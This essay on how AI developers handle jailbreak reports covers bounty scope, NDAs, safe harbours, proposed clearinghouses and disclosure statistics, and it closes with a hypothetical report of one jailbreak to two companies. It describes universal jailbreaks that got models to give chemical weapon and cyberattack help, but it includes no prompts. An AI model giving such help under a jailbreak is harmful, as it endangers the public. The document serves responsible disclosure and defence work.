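Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) and the general bounty rules it published in May 2026 both exclude jailbreaks but invite people to report them by email. The two documents give different addresses, and neither makes clear whether someone who sends a jailbreak will get a reply within three business days, as Anthropic promises for software flaws. Because the email option exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to safely disclose a jailbreak involving weapons directly to developers is slightly too strong in Anthropic's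 case.

An address for reporting jailbreaks is useful only if somebody reads the messages. xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, also had one. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. One case doesn't show how the company treats other reports, but a report this serious deserved a reply from a person.

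### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

In 2024, Google gave three reasons why jailbreaks are hard to handle in a program that rewards people for reporting flaws. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its impact is hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, which would make a complete fix impossible.

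*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) adds a practical reason for using the feedback buttons. The buttons record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem and retrain the model.

Duplicates and the number of jailbreaks are good reasons not to pay for every report, but Google could still accept reports without paying, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks. The argument about sessions is weaker still when the harm is serious, because someone who gets help with a pathogen can hurt people who have never used Gemini.

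The feedback buttons work better for reporting a single bad answer than for reporting a universal jailbreak. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they got no acknowledgement and found no way to describe the attack method, which is what a developer most needs to know.

OpenAI once had a similar policy. In its 2024 bounty terms on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts such programmes, it wrote that model safety issues were not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It now pays for biological jailbreaks, but its general programme still excludes other jailbreaks. Limiting the subject and setting the questions in advance makes reports easier to grade and compare, which addresses part of Google's objection. Google said in 2024 that it planned to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks, including how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

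### What the confidentiality terms forbid

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may reveal the programme's existence and their participation in it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may publish any data they submit. OpenAI's April terms put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA, and its July programme also requires one.

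The developers have good reasons for much of this secrecy. A list of test questions shows which details specialists consider dangerous, and the risks of publishing prompts and answers, described earlier, can remain even after developers fix the vulnerability.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm. But the current terms also forbid a participant from saying, even a year after the fix, that she found a universal jailbreak. That statement would help an attacker very little, so there is little security reason to suppress it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

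The NDAs also leave it unclear whether a participant can warn another company whose model has the same weakness. For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic promises never to restrict such warnings and asks finders to report separately to every affected organisation. Someone who finds a misconfigured Anthropic server therefore has clearer permission to warn others than someone who finds a biological jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

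The cyber programme has no NDA. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to Anthropic's need to show the US government a credible process after the export controls in June. The timing supports this explanation, since Anthropic announced the programme in the same post as the end of the controls. But cyber and biological risks also differ, because a software maker can repair a known flaw, while no patch can undo help with a pathogen. This could justify stricter secrecy about biological answers, though not about the number of successful jailbreaks.

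Strict terms may also discourage people from reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one interested red-teamer who wrote online that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially without guaranteed payment. These are individual opinions, and the companies don't publish how many people decline to sign.

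### Legal protection for finders

A researcher who tests for jailbreaks usually has to break the developer's rules by trying to get harmful answers. The developer could close her account or, in principle, sue her. Software companies often reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to act against people who do good-faith research within stated limits.

Anthropic offers a safe harbour for research that follows its disclosure policy. In that policy, it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the scope but also invites reports of jailbreaks. A researcher might reasonably conclude that Anthropic wouldn't sue over reports it invited, but Anthropic doesn't clearly promise this. Google's rules on prohibited uses of its AI have exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. These may cover some research, but the researcher still has to judge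 whether her tests qualify.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to protect good-faith safety research from both legal action and account suspensions. Protection from suspension matters because a ban can end a study within minutes, long before any legal dispute begins. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group also proposed standard flaw reports, programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected.

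Developers may also have legal reasons not to acknowledge a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks might later help people sue the developer for negligence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability in April 2026, though it later withdrew that support. This shows that OpenAI cared about lawsuits, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of them, since a shortage of staff could explain an unanswered email just as well.

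### Proposals for a better system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- Limit NDAs to prompts and harmful outputs, as described earlier, and let finders tell governments and other affected companies.
- Publish grading rules in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them, and ideally let finders appeal to an independent expert. If the company overrules the expert, its leadership should sign off and the decision should count in published statistics.
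- Accept reports all year on a wide range of harms, including cyberattacks and weapons.
- Regularly share jailbreak data and successful defences with other developers.

The two biology bounties already run all year, so the third change is mainly needed for other subjects. Grading is a bigger problem. Anthropic pays at its own discretion, using an internal rubric, so a participant can't check why a report earned nothing. Even FAR.AI, which has many contacts at developers, reports that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

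For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. Someone who finds a jailbreak would report it once, to the clearinghouse, which would verify the finder's identity, grade the jailbreak with help from outside specialists, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay them from a fund the developers support.

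Some parts of this already exist. FLARE-AI, which researchers from six universities released in July 2026, sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. FLARE-AI is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask members to publish how much they use the agreement. An independent finder can't rely on it, because a company has to accept her report before it can pass anything on.

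0DIN's *Program Scope* describes an independent bounty program that buys reports about many companies' models. It pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. The short advisories in 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* give the type of technique and a severity rating, and state that several models are affected. Publishing advisories about jailbreaks is therefore practical. But some of 0DIN's advisories describe the trick in enough detail for a reader to try it, which would be too much for an attack involving weapons.

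A US executive order of 2 June 2026 established an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It is unclear from Anthropic's post whether the clearinghouse will handle jailbreaks or only flaws in ordinary software.

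CNAS would give the government a larger role. Besides grading jailbreaks, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would meet developers every month and decide when the public could learn about an attack. These agencies can keep dangerous material secure and get a developer's attention. However, the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence and might prefer to keep a useful attack secret. A fixed limit on how long they can delay publication would reduce that risk.

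Any clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working attacks that thieves would want. It could reduce the danger by keeping prompts on computers without an internet connection and deleting harmful answers after grading them.

The clearinghouse's hardest problem would be making a reluctant developer act. CERT/CC can publish a software flaw when the embargo ends, but no responsible body would publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons. Developers know this, so a threat to publish one wouldn't be credible. The clearinghouse could instead publish the age and severity of each developer's unfixed reports without describing the technique. That would embarrass slow developers while telling attackers little except that a weakness exists.

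### What silence tells a reader

Suppose two companies' models each had ten universal jailbreaks last year. One company lets finders publish after a fix, and eight do. The other requires permanent confidentiality, and the public learns of only one jailbreak, from someone who never joined its bounty programme. Counting public reports would make the more open company's model look much less safe, although the two models were equally easy to break.

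Public silence can be very weak evidence that nobody has found an attack, as the formula for updating odds from the discussion of secret evidence shows. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that somebody has already found a universal jailbreak for a model. If 80% of such discoveries become public, silence cuts the odds to about 0.2, or a 17% chance. If only 10% become public, silence cuts them only to 0.9, or a 47% chance.

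The public record can also overcount attacks. Five people may post the same trick under different names, and some jailbreaks announced online don't work. Confidential reports at least go to somebody who checks them. The two counts therefore can't simply be added together.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures published for each model on how often people jailbreak it, how severe the jailbreaks are, and how long fixes take. A few more figures would make these easier to interpret.

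| Figure to publish for each model | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Number of active testers, hours spent and reports received | Taking an unused channel for a secure model |
| Successful jailbreaks at each severity level, with the definition of success | Taking silence for security |
| Number of distinct techniques | Counting one trick several times |
| Time to fix, and the share of reports still open after 90 days | Overlooking the hardest cases |
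| Success rate of unseen variants after the fix | Taking a block on one wording for a fix |
| Number of grades that finders disputed, and the outcomes | Missing a company that marks its own failures leniently |

The fourth row needs both the average time to fix and the share of jailbreaks still open, because the average includes only jailbreaks that have been fixed. If a company fixes eight jailbreaks in five days each and leaves two open for 200 days, its average time to fix is five days, even though 20% of the jailbreaks are still open.

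Developers can publish such figures without revealing how an attack works, as Anthropic did in January 2026 with its counts of high-risk vulnerabilities. Publishing them on a fixed schedule for every model would stop companies from reporting only good results. Figures about unresolved reports may need a delay, since announcing that a model has an unfixed universal jailbreak would encourage attackers to look for it.

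### One jailbreak, two developers

Nadia, a security engineer, finds a way to get cyberattack help from a model made by an imaginary company, Heron. The method works on 14 of her 20 test requests within ten tries per request. It also works on 9 of the 20 with a model from Heron's competitor, Plover. She saves just enough evidence to prove this, notes the model versions and settings, and stops testing.

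Heron runs a bounty that pays $30,000 but requires an NDA covering all findings. Plover has only a feedback button. If Nadia joins the bounty first, she may not be free to warn Plover. She therefore asks Heron for written permission to warn Plover and to publish a summary later. Heron refuses to change the bounty's terms but agrees to accept her report without payment. She gives up the money and sends the report to both companies through an independent coordinator, with a 90-day embargo.

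| Day | Heron | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Reproduces the attack | Tries one request ten times, gets ten refusals and closes the report |
| 12 | Starts work on a patch | Tries the request 30 more times at the coordinator's urging, and succeeds |
| 21 | Blocks the original wording, but unseen variants work on 8 of 20 requests | Starts work on a patch |
| 40 | Releases a second patch, after which variants work on 1 of 20 | Still working |
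| 85 | No change | Has a patch ready for testing and asks for two more weeks |
| 104 | No change | Releases the patch, after which variants work on 2 of 20 |

Plover's first response was an honest mistake. The attack works about one time in ten on the request Plover chose, so ten tries will all fail 35% of the time, while 30 tries will all fail only 4% of the time. If Nadia had sent a video instead of a success rate, Plover might never have tried again.

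The coordinator allows the extra two weeks because Plover has a finished patch and a release date. On day 104, the coordinator publishes an advisory with Nadia's name, both companies' names, the dates of the report and the fixes, and the success rates before and after. The advisory describes the class of attack but omits the prompts, because the variants still work occasionally and nobody has tested every other company's model. Two days later, a third developer tries attacks of that class on its own model and finds that it answers 11 of the 20 requests.

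If Nadia had taken the $30,000, Heron would probably have fixed its model just as quickly. But Plover and the third company might still be vulnerable, and a customer comparing the three models would have found no record of a jailbreak for any of them.
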